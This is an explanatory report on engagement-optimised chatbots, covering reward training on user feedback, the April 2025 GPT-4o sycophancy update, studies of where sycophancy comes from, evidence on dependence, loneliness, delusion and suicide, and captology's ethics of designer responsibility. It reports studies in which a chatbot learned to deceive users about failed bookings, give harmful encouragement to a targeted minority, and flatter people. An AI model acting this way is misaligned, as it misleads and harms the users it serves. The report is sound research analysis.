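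The abstract reports conversations up to 70% longer and a rise of more than 30% in retention, the share of users who are still active after a given time. The retention figure matches a thirty-day test on new users, which compared three reward models with no reward model. The 70% is harder to trace, since the largest rise in the paper's results tables is 51%, and the text still has "X%" where some numbers should be.

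| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% rise could mean going from 10% of users to 13%. The reward for continued chat lengthened conversations the most but improved retention the least, which suggests that people will sometimes prolong a conversation they don't much want to repeat. In another test, a reward model that predicted top star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length and retention but did not examine the content of the winning replies.

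*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta trained the company's general-purpose assistant to earn heart reactions, which users gave to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active in their second week. They trained three versions that differed only in the weight placed on hearts. In live tests, the version with the heaviest weight received 28% more hearts than one with no weight on them, with the largest gains in areas such as role-play, relationship support and companionship. Its helpfulness score was also 16% lower.

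Nobody at Meta had planned the main side effect, which was that the chatbot said "bye" more often. People often give a heart as they sign off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The most heavily trained version wrote "bye" in 2.8% of its replies, compared with 0.7% originally, and sometimes repeated it to a user who was still talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta's researchers had picked hearts as the signal because of their link with retention, but the training rewarded hearts rather than retention itself. The result was the reverse of the clingy farewells that De Freitas and colleagues found on companion apps.

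A later Meta project had engagement itself as its stated goal. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta measured breadth, roughly the share of days on which people used the characters, and depth, how much people used them if they used them at all. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and these rankings supplied the main reward. Meta also used models that predicted whether a user would write again within ten minutes or press thumbs up to help select training examples.

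Of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch in July 2024, seven raised engagement in week-long A/B tests, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The other lowered depth by 2.9%. The reward model had scored that version above its predecessor in 71% of comparisons on users' conversations but only 44% on internal ones, and the team concluded that the training had exploited quirks of the reward model. The team now treats a rate above 65% as a warning. Safety filters and reviewers also checked every version before release. But the main measures of reply quality that Nie and colleagues list include emoji, preachiness and needless refusals, and do not include flattery or dependence.

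### A chatbot that manipulates only some users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what might happen if some users approved of harmful replies. Testing this on real people would have been costly and ethically doubtful, so language models simulated the users and gave the feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. Over several rounds, they trained it towards replies that earned approval and away from replies that did not.

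In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about an urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approved when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, it was encouraging them. In another, a chatbot's booking tool failed and users reacted badly to hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

Those results follow fairly directly from the feedback the researchers built in. A less obvious result appeared when only 2% of the therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background details in the conversation, and gave them that encouragement while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

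This can happen because the formula applies separately to each context, which includes whatever the chatbot has been told about the user. Suppose that in the business-plan example, flattery scores 1 point higher with 2% of users and 1 point lower with the rest. Flattery then rises from 20% to 65% for the small group and falls to 3% for everyone else. The overall rate drops to 4.5%, so a company that tracked only the average would conclude that its chatbot had become more candid.

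Standard tests also missed the problem. The chatbot that had learned to target 2% of users scored no worse than the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues then tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training data improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but not with the failed bookings. There the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

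The experiment doesn't show how many real users give feedback of this kind. It suggests that a small minority could be enough to produce manipulation if the chatbot has information that distinguishes them from other users. A model trained on paid annotators' ratings usually has no information about the annotator, whereas a companion app with a memory has plenty about its user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

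OpenAI had a related problem in a product that 500 million people used each week. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

GPT-4o was then a main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in a year. For each one, engineers combined several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users liked the reply. This time they added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when they tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

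That can happen without any change to what the main signal rewards. Suppose it marks flattery down by 1 point, while the thumbs data mark it up by 1.5. If the thumbs data carry a fifth of the total weight, flattery loses half a point overall. If they carry half of it, flattery gains a quarter of a point, and the training starts to favour it. (OpenAI has not published its actual weights.)

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results over its testers' impressions. No release test measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

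OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, and to give more weight to testers' judgement.

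The New York Times later reported that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success for ChatGPT, according to a summary by The Decoder, a technology news site. In this account, a candidate that staff called "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic. In its post-mortem, OpenAI refers only to "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, and says that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. The accounts therefore differ on how much the company knew before it went ahead.

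If the newspaper's account is right, engagement shaped the update even if return visits were never part of the reward. A company that trains several candidate models and releases the one with the best return rate is selecting models for engagement, as Chai's software did with single replies.

### Does sycophancy need an engagement target?

A rival explanation does not involve engagement. People like agreement, so they rate agreeable replies more highly, and ordinary preference training amplifies that tendency. Shapira and colleagues' mathematics applies equally well to this case, because the formula does not depend on why a reply scored highly. But research from 2026 only partly supports this explanation.

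*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) looked for this taste in three datasets of human choices between replies. People chose the more agreeable reply more often, but by only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and agreement was often appropriate because the user was right. The datasets differed sharply when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, the more agreeable reply led by 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries to capture diverse values, it trailed by 2.3. Public votes are closer to thumbs-up ratings than a recruited panel's choices are, so the result is a reason to be warier of user approval than of preference data in general.

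Even a slight preference can have a large effect if training optimises for it strongly enough. If people choose flattery over candour by 55% to 45%, the Bradley–Terry reward gap is only 0.2. With a KL penalty coefficient (β) of 0.1, training on that gap raises flattery from 20% to 65% of responses.

Other evidence points to earlier stages of training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, examined three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. They tested whether the models gave up correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, and protected users' self-image when giving personal advice. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample replies, the models were on average about as sycophantic as the finished versions. On personal advice, for example, Tülu 3's sycophancy score was 47.5% after pretraining,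 74.5% after supervised fine-tuning and 73.7% after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine such comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

Earlier studies may have disagreed partly because they measured different things. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that after pretraining, models already defer to a claim included in the question, and defer more when it comes from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But these models mostly kept a correct answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Models with further training gave in much more often. In the two model families where the researchers could check, this weakness had appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced it in one family and increased it in the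 other.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives preference training a larger role. In experiments on OLMo 3, which Yang and colleagues also studied, sycophantic agreement emerged during preference training even though the data were neutral, and filtering out as many as 60,000 examples had little effect. The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because OLMo 3 was the only one of Yang and colleagues' three models in which preference training raised sycophancy on all three tests, by two to four points.

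Some causes have little to do with human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an automated judge whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy, which they had selected as likely to cause trouble. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than with instructions that played those values down. Placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, without any training. OpenAI had also seen cases where memory made sycophancy worse.

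A developer can therefore end up with a sycophantic chatbot without pursuing engagement. But the stage-by-stage studies used open research models, not companion apps tuned on live traffic, so they can't show how much sycophancy an engagement reward would add. Han and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of user approval, because their three versions differed only in the weight on hearts. As the weight rose, the tone became more gushing and the helpfulness score fell, but they did not measure sycophancy.

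### What the developer intended

ChatGPT users quoted from online discussions in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* also disagree about the cause of sycophancy. Some regard it as a by-product of training, while others think the company chose it to keep people coming back. These explanations differ on whether the company intended the sycophancy, and Fogg's definition of persuasion includes intent.

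If ordinary training is the cause, the developer may have meant only to make the chatbot helpful, not to prolong its use. But users' liking for praise doesn't make them responsible. As Yang and colleagues argue, if sycophancy comes mostly from pretraining and sample replies, the developer's choice of data contributes more to it than users' preferences do.

An engagement reward does meet Fogg's definition, because the developer wants people to use the chatbot more, even if nobody intended the training to achieve this through flattery or guilt. The reward doesn't prove that the developer intended to manipulate users, but under captology's ethics designers can still be responsible for some effects they didn't intend. Intent can also arise later, if a team finds guilt-inducing replies in its logs, sees that they bring users back and decides to keep them.

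The chatbot's own explanations are poor evidence on any of this. When Williams and colleagues had their manipulative model write out its reasoning before it replied, the text almost always presented the harmful advice as good for the user. They warned that this text may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply. An investigator would learn more from the company's records of which user actions it rewarded, how much weight it gave them and which test results it based the release on.

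## What harm does engagement-optimised design do, and how strong is the evidence?

Critics of engagement-optimised chatbots allege four main harms: emotional dependence, the loss of relationships with other people, stronger delusions, and self-harm or suicide. Researchers have run several large experiments on dependence and relationships. They can't ethically wait for suicides in an experiment, and much of the evidence on delusions comes from doctors' accounts of individual patients.

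### Heavy users and lonely users

Heavy users of chatbots tend to be worse off than light users. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which they asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Those who used it for longer finished the study lonelier, less sociable and more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels. The regression coefficient for daily use was 0.10 for emotional dependence, on a five-point scale, and 0.03 for loneliness, on a four-point scale.

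This part of the result isn't experimental, though. The researchers randomly assigned whether each person typed, spoke to a neutral voice or spoke to an engaging one, and whether they discussed personal topics, impersonal ones or anything they liked, but not how long they talked. Extra time with the chatbot may have made people lonelier, or people having a lonely month may have turned to it more. Something else, such as losing a job, could have caused both. If the loneliness came first, heavy use is a symptom, and taking the chatbot away might not help.

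Lonely people make up a large share of some chatbots' users. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) mentions a study of students who used chatbots built on GPT-3, in which 90% were lonely, a much higher rate than among comparable students.

People's own choices can mislead researchers in other ways too. Alongside the trial, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over a sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Most signs of emotion appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in text ones. In the trial, which assigned people to voice or text at random, the text conversations were more emotional. The two analyses counted slightly differently, but a likely explanation is that people choose voice when they already want an emotional conversation,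 so the pattern in ordinary use may not mean that voice makes people more emotional.

Phang and colleagues also found that a small group of heavy users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. Even among the heaviest voice users who answered a survey, only a minority thought of ChatGPT as a friend. An average over all users therefore reveals little about the people most likely to be in trouble.

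### Emotional dependence

Chatbots allegedly create dependence by showing affection, talking about themselves and expressing interest in the user. The user is said to grow attached, feel worse without the chatbot, and keep seeking it out even when the conversations have become less enjoyable. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested much of this account on 2,028 British adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

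The researchers controlled the chatbot's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity as it wrote. Adding the vector made the model "relationship-seeking": it expressed emotion, claimed experiences of its own and showed an interest in the person. Subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Each participant used a chatbot set to one of five strengths, from −1 to +1. The table gives the average difference between the warm and cold versions.

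| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points out of 100 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it | +2.7 |
| Wanting AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Emotional health (depression, anxiety, well-being) | 0.00 standard deviations |
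| Social health (loneliness, social connection) | +0.04 standard deviations (no clear difference) |

People were randomly assigned to versions, so these differences are good evidence that warm behaviour causes attachment. The effects were strongest at a moderate setting of 0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored about 0.28, so ordinary assistants already show some of this warm behaviour.

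Attachment and enjoyment also diverged. In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap had narrowed to 4 points. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week for everyone, and slightly faster with the warm versions. Much of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so some of it may be ordinary regret that something is ending.

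Kirk and colleagues then looked for participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependency. About 23% fitted it. They estimated that for every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, one more would develop the pattern, or roughly 25% of warm-version users against 21% of cold-version users. Among people who also discussed emotional topics, the estimate was one in 11. The one-in-23 figure passed a one-sided test at p = 0.025, which is borderline by the usual two-sided standard. Fitting the pattern also falls far short of a diagnosis, because it would include someone who, over the month, became slightly sadder to stop using the chatbot and liked it slightly less.

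Other results complicate the link between human-like design and dependence. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, and this made little difference to most outcomes, although one might expect memory to deepen attachment. In Fang and colleagues' trial, people who used the engaging voice finished less dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. However, that comparison holds daily use constant, and the engaging voice also kept people talking for longer (6.2 minutes a day against 4.4). The comparison therefore leaves out any dependence the voice causes by making people talk more.

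Users may also bring much of the attachment with them. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 people who already had AI companions, then had 110 of them talk to a plain research chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw it quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge from the third week. Their view of their own companion strongly predicted their view of the new chatbot. The study included only people who already had companions, so it can't show how newcomers would react. But it suggests that experienced users can come to see a chatbot not designed for companionship in a similar way to their own companion.

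People can form a habit without forming a relationship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Dependence in the full sense means use that is hard to reduce and crowds out other parts of life. The trials offer little direct evidence of it, partly because they paid members of the public to talk to a chatbot for a few minutes a day. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28. Someone who spends four hours a night with a companion app is well outside that range.

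### Displaced relationships

A chatbot could displace other people by taking up the time users would have spent talking to them, or the occasions for doing so. It could also make other people seem like harder work.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had half of 625 American ChatGPT users stay off AI assistants for two weeks and the other half for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked for ChatGPT messages sent from any device. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The two-week group also saw more people in person and felt better supported, but their mood and working hours did not clearly change.

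Two weeks after the experiment, the gap in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey. Some participants said they had asked family for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have used a chatbot.

The trial has some weaknesses. Everyone knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for two weeks may expect to feel better. The two-week group could earn $80 for complying and the one-day group less than $6, which may be why 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey but only 74% of the one-day group did. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they reweighted the data to account for this difference in completion rates.

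This study is still some of the best evidence that chatbots displace human contact, but it doesn't implicate engagement-optimised design. About 84% of participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and only 3% of conversation topics concerned relationships or personal reflection. A businesslike chatbot would replace a phone call about a recipe just as well as a flirtatious chatbot would. People who spent more time with AI each day also did not benefit more from stopping, although people with older accounts did.

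Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a design feature in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it twelve times over three weeks. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their social lives than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people.

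A statistical analysis suggested that satisfaction fell because the chatbot made people feel almost as well understood as their friends did. In a separate experiment with 592 people, those who had just talked to the sycophantic version expected that making a friend, relative or partner understand them would take more effort. All these effects were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. They were no larger among people with weak social ties, which counts against the idea that only isolated users are susceptible.

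The researchers chose topics on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects might be weaker in everyday use. But they might also be stronger, because the chatbots forgot everything between sessions and the experiment lasted only three weeks.

Longer studies follow people who chose their own chatbots. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were then using chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Both links were modest, and multiplying them gives an indirect effect of only about 0.02 standard deviations.

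The order of events is also unclear, because all three measurements came from the follow-up survey. The results fit the displacement theory, but they would look the same if people had become depressed, stopped seeing friends and then started talking to a chatbot to fill the gap. How heavily someone used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being a year later.

### Relief from loneliness

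Zhang and colleagues cite several studies finding that companion chatbots make people less lonely, including one co-written by Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on manipulative farewells. The same product can comfort people and then pressure them to stay when they try to leave.

The month-long trials found some benefits, though mostly brief ones. In Kirk and colleagues' study, people felt better straight after talking to a warm version than a cold one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this advantage shrank over the month. Those who discussed emotional topics finished with about the same emotional health as people who had only one conversation, four weeks earlier. In Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness fell very slightly across all groups, but everyone used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to rule out the season or the holidays as the cause.

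These results don't necessarily conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that people became less lonely when they stopped using AI. Experiments that measure mood before and after a chat test whether using a chatbot in a lonely moment is better than not using one. Zhao and colleagues compared two weeks with AI to two weeks in which people had to find other ways to get things done, often with other people's help. A chatbot could ease loneliness on a given evening and still leave someone slightly lonelier over a month. For a person with nobody to call, it might ease loneliness that evening without making it worse over the month. Zhao and colleagues' participants used AI mainly for work and information, so their results are a poor guide to how losing a companion app would affect a housebound person.

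### Certainty and delusion

Agreement from a chatbot can make people surer of themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that chatbots across 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The chatbots also sided with the user in 51% of the quarrels tested where readers of an internet forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

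In the most realistic of the paper's three experiments, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. Compared with people whose chatbot disapproved of their behaviour, those who got the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were about 13% more likely to want to use it again. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to this trust and willingness to return, which is much weaker than emotional dependence. In another of the experiments, telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not weaken its influence.

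Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a disapproving one probably makes its effect look larger than comparing it with a neutral one would. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version, because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation, the sycophantic version had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two studies used different measures, but some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving chatbot talking people out of their position.

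A delusion is far more serious than overconfidence about a quarrel. The proposed path to delusion is that a chatbot keeps affirming an odd idea, the user sees fewer people who might question it, and the user loses sleep by chatting late into the night, which makes paranoid thinking more likely. Engagement-optimised design could contribute to each step, and the lost sleep would matter even if every reply were sensible.

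*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes the illness of a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She had an unhappy marriage, a two-year-old who was often ill, and a demanding job to return to. About a year before she saw the doctors, she began to confide in a chatbot, and her use grew to several hours a day, often late at night. At first it improved her mood. Then she noticed that its replies were very like what she wished her husband would say, and concluded that he was secretly writing them. Later she believed that the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them.

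She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy. Because all of these changed together, her recovery doesn't show how much the chatbot had contributed. It clearly shaped the content of her delusion, since the delusion was about the chatbot. But the case doesn't show whether she would have become psychotic without it, perhaps with a delusion about something else. Treuer and Incze acknowledge this, and point out that people in the early stages of psychosis may be drawn to chatbots. They also don't name the product or quote its replies, so their account can't link her illness to a particular design.

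Case reports can't show how common a problem is. If 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for reasons unconnected with chatbots, a product with 100 million users would have 20,000 such cases a year among its users, and some of those people would have been talking to the chatbot constantly. Doctors are also more likely to write up a striking case than an ordinary one. The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbots within a year, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislative commission JCOTS. To tell from such a count whether chatbots raise the risk, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use chatbots have crises.

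Treuer and Incze also review the research on chatbots and psychosis. They found a few case reports and theoretical articles but little systematic data. Case reports can justify further research and give doctors a reason to ask patients about chatbots and sleep, but they are weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. It is more plausible that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion someone already has, because the experiments on agreement support part of the mechanism.

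### Self-harm and suicide

A suicidal person may confide in a chatbot instead of someone who could intervene. Features that increase engagement could make this more dangerous if they lead the chatbot to agree that the person's situation is hopeless, or to keep the person talking when it should direct them to help.

The direct evidence consists of individual cases, including the deaths at issue in lawsuits against AI companies. Some cases include long chat logs, so they can be more informative about the chatbot's behaviour than a typical clinical report. But they come to public attention because someone died, and nobody publishes comparable logs from users in similar distress who survived.

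Tests of chatbots' behaviour add some indirect evidence. Cheng and colleagues gave models thousands of statements about potentially harmful actions, ranging from self-harm to forging a signature, and on average the models endorsed 47% of the actions. The statements covered twenty categories, so the rate for self-harm alone could be very different. In Fang and colleagues' trial, an automated classifier judged that the chatbot overlooked a user's distress and didn't suggest contacting anyone in about 4% of messages in the neutral voice and about 3% in the engaging voice. So a neutral manner evidently doesn't make a chatbot safe for someone in distress.

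Chatbots may also prevent some suicides. Fang et al. and Kirk et al. both cite the study of students who used GPT-3 chatbots as evidence that a chatbot can help people with suicidal thoughts. A design change could therefore cause deaths as well as prevent them, and only the deaths appear in lawsuits, not the suicides that were prevented.

The randomised trials so far are too small to settle the balance of harm and benefit. If a trial of 2,000 people recorded no cases of some outcome, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 2,000, by a standard statistical rule. Among a billion users, that rate would mean about 1.5 million cases. Suicide is rare enough that even a large increase in risk could go unnoticed in every trial described here. The evidence that chatbot design affects the suicide rate, in either direction, is therefore very weak.

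### Population averages and individual cases

JCOTS reached a similar view of the overall evidence in August 2026. It found little scientific support for the claim that chatbots' design features cause emotional or relational harm across a population, and attributed this to the newness of the technology and the number of social and psychological factors involved. But it also pointed to growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with such harm, and to wide agreement among researchers that engagement-maximising design is a concern. It still recommended legislation, partly so that independent researchers could get better information from companies.

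The finding is fair if "harm" means illness or a serious loss of functioning. It would be too strong for milder effects, because Kirk et al. and Ibrahim et al. randomised design features and found changes in attachment and social satisfaction. Zhao et al. published their trial after the JCOTS report, but they varied access to AI rather than its design.

None of these trials compared a model trained to maximise engagement with an otherwise identical one and then measured users' well-being. Companies are well placed to run such a trial, since Chai and Meta already run randomised tests of differently trained models. However, the results those two companies have published don't include any measure of users' loneliness.

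A chatbot can seriously harm a few people without measurably changing the average across a population. Kirk and colleagues estimated that warm behaviour changed average emotional health by somewhere between −0.05 and +0.05 standard deviations. If it left one user in fifty a full standard deviation worse off and had no effect on anyone else, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, well inside that range. The average could also hide a large benefit to a few lonely people.

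One well-documented tragedy can't establish how often a design causes harm, or that the design was responsible in a similar case. Investigators have to look at what the chatbot wrote, when the person's condition changed, and what else was happening in their life. They might find from a chat log that the chatbot discouraged someone from confiding in a relative just before they stopped doing so. Establishing what that person would have done without the chatbot is much harder, but population studies can help by showing what usually happens to similar people.

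## What does captology hold a designer responsible for?

Captology's main rule about responsibility is that designers answer for the effects they intend and any harmful effects they could reasonably have predicted. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander proposed it in *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999), part of a computing magazine's special section on captology. It is a moral rule that resembles the legal idea of foreseeability, but a designer could break it without breaking any law.

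### Motivations, methods and outcomes

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander judged a persuasive act by the persuader's motivation, the method and the outcome. They distinguished motivation from intent. For example, three people might share the intent of getting a stranger to eat more fruit and vegetables but have different motivations. One wants the stranger to have a better life, which is a good motivation. Another has a family farm to support, which is more or less neutral. The third hopes the stranger will get a bad piece of fruit and be sick, which is a bad motivation.

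Most chatbot companies are in the farmer's position. Wanting income doesn't make a design wrong, and in neutral cases like this Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander gave more weight to the method and the outcome. They proposed eight principles, which in shortened form are:

1. The intended outcome should not be one that people would consider unethical if it came about without the technology or without any persuasion.
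2. The motivation should not be one that people would consider unethical behind more traditional persuasion.
3. The creators must consider, deal with and take responsibility for all reasonably predictable outcomes of the technology's use.
4. They must respect users' privacy at least as much as their own.
5. A technology that passes personal information about a user to a third party needs close scrutiny.
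6. The creators should disclose their motivations, methods and intended outcomes, unless this would significantly undermine an otherwise ethical goal.
7. The technology must not misinform people in order to persuade them.
8. The creators should never try to persuade people of something if they would not consent to the same persuasion themselves. (They called this the golden rule.)

Most of these read like absolute duties, but Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander defended them mainly by their consequences, as rules that do more good than harm if designers always follow them. They also suggested treating the rules as risk factors, so that the more of them a design breaks, the more likely it is to be unethical.

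### Praise, fault and predictability

The third principle depends on what counts as reasonably predictable. Suppose the stranger eats a kumquat and dies of an allergic reaction. Few people are allergic to kumquats, so Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander would not hold the persuader responsible, but they would if the allergy were common. *Analyzing the Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (Berdichevsky, Fogg and colleagues, 2007) gives two similar cases about software that promotes condoms. Enough people are allergic to latex that the designer should warn users about it, but the designer isn't responsible for a user who slips while opening the packet and dies of a head injury.

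The 1999 article includes a flow chart with six possible verdicts on the designer:

| Outcome | If it is ethical | If it is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | Praiseworthy | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended but reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Responsible and at fault |
| Unintended and not reasonably predictable | Not responsible | Not responsible |

Designers therefore get blamed for bad side effects they could have predicted but get no credit for good ones. The maker of a homework chatbot could not claim credit for unintentionally making some pupils less lonely, even if that effect was easy to predict. This seems inconsistent with the third principle, which covers all reasonably predictable outcomes, good or bad. But it makes sense if the chart is mainly meant to stop designers from excusing harm by saying they didn't intend it.

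Designers are also to blame for harms they could have predicted if they had looked for them. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander wrote that reasonable prediction takes "significant user testing and holistic forward thinking". Their example was a computerised doll that cries at all hours to discourage teenagers from becoming parents. It might cry on the night before an important exam, or a student might enjoy looking after it and want a real baby sooner. They considered both outcomes reasonably predictable, and suggested an emergency off switch or supervision by a teacher.

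The kumquat example works less well for a product with millions of users, because it treats a rare harm as an unpredictable one. Suppose a certain kind of reply sets off a serious crisis in one user in 100,000. Someone persuading a single stranger could reasonably ignore that risk, but a company with 10 million users should expect about 100 crises, even though it can't tell who will have them. The rule is more useful for chatbots if "predictable" means a designer could expect the harm to happen to somebody.

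### Who shares the responsibility

Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander also considered a slot machine with a compelling multimedia story that entices people to gamble away their savings. They held that the machine isn't at fault, because computers can't form intentions or make choices. Its creators and purchasers are responsible for the motivations, methods and outcomes built into it, and they share responsibility with the gambler for the decision to gamble.

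Sharing responsibility doesn't necessarily reduce anyone's part of it. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander agreed with the ethicist Kenneth Andersen that in simple cases of persuasion, everyone involved is fully accountable. If Brian convinces Fannie to murder Jeff, both are fully responsible for the murder.

With a companion chatbot, several companies may be in Brian's position. A small business that rents a model and writes the character's instructions is both a purchaser and a creator, and the model's developer is also a creator. Individual employees are responsible too. Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander considered a programmer who builds persuasive software more accountable than an artist who paints someone else's billboard, because the software goes on to persuade people actively.

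### Fogg's gains, losses and six concerns

In his 1998 paper, a year before the eight principles, Fogg suggested a simpler way to spot trouble. He listed four questionable technologies and asked who stood to gain and who stood to lose from each.

| Technology | Who gains | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| A slot machine that uses animation and narration to make gambling more compelling | Manufacturer and casinos | Individuals (money, time) |
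| A system that records what employees do on the web | Company | Employees (privacy, trust) |
| A system that monitors whether restaurant staff wash their hands | Restaurant patrons | Employees (privacy, trust) |
| Software that seems to require registration and sends the company personal information | Company | Users (personal information) |

Fogg admitted that the table was highly subjective. In his 2003 book, *Persuasive Technology*, he expanded the method into seven steps. The analyst lists everyone with a stake and what each could gain and lose, then identifies who has the most to gain and who has the most to lose. The last two steps are to judge these gains and losses in terms of values and acknowledge the values and assumptions behind the analysis.

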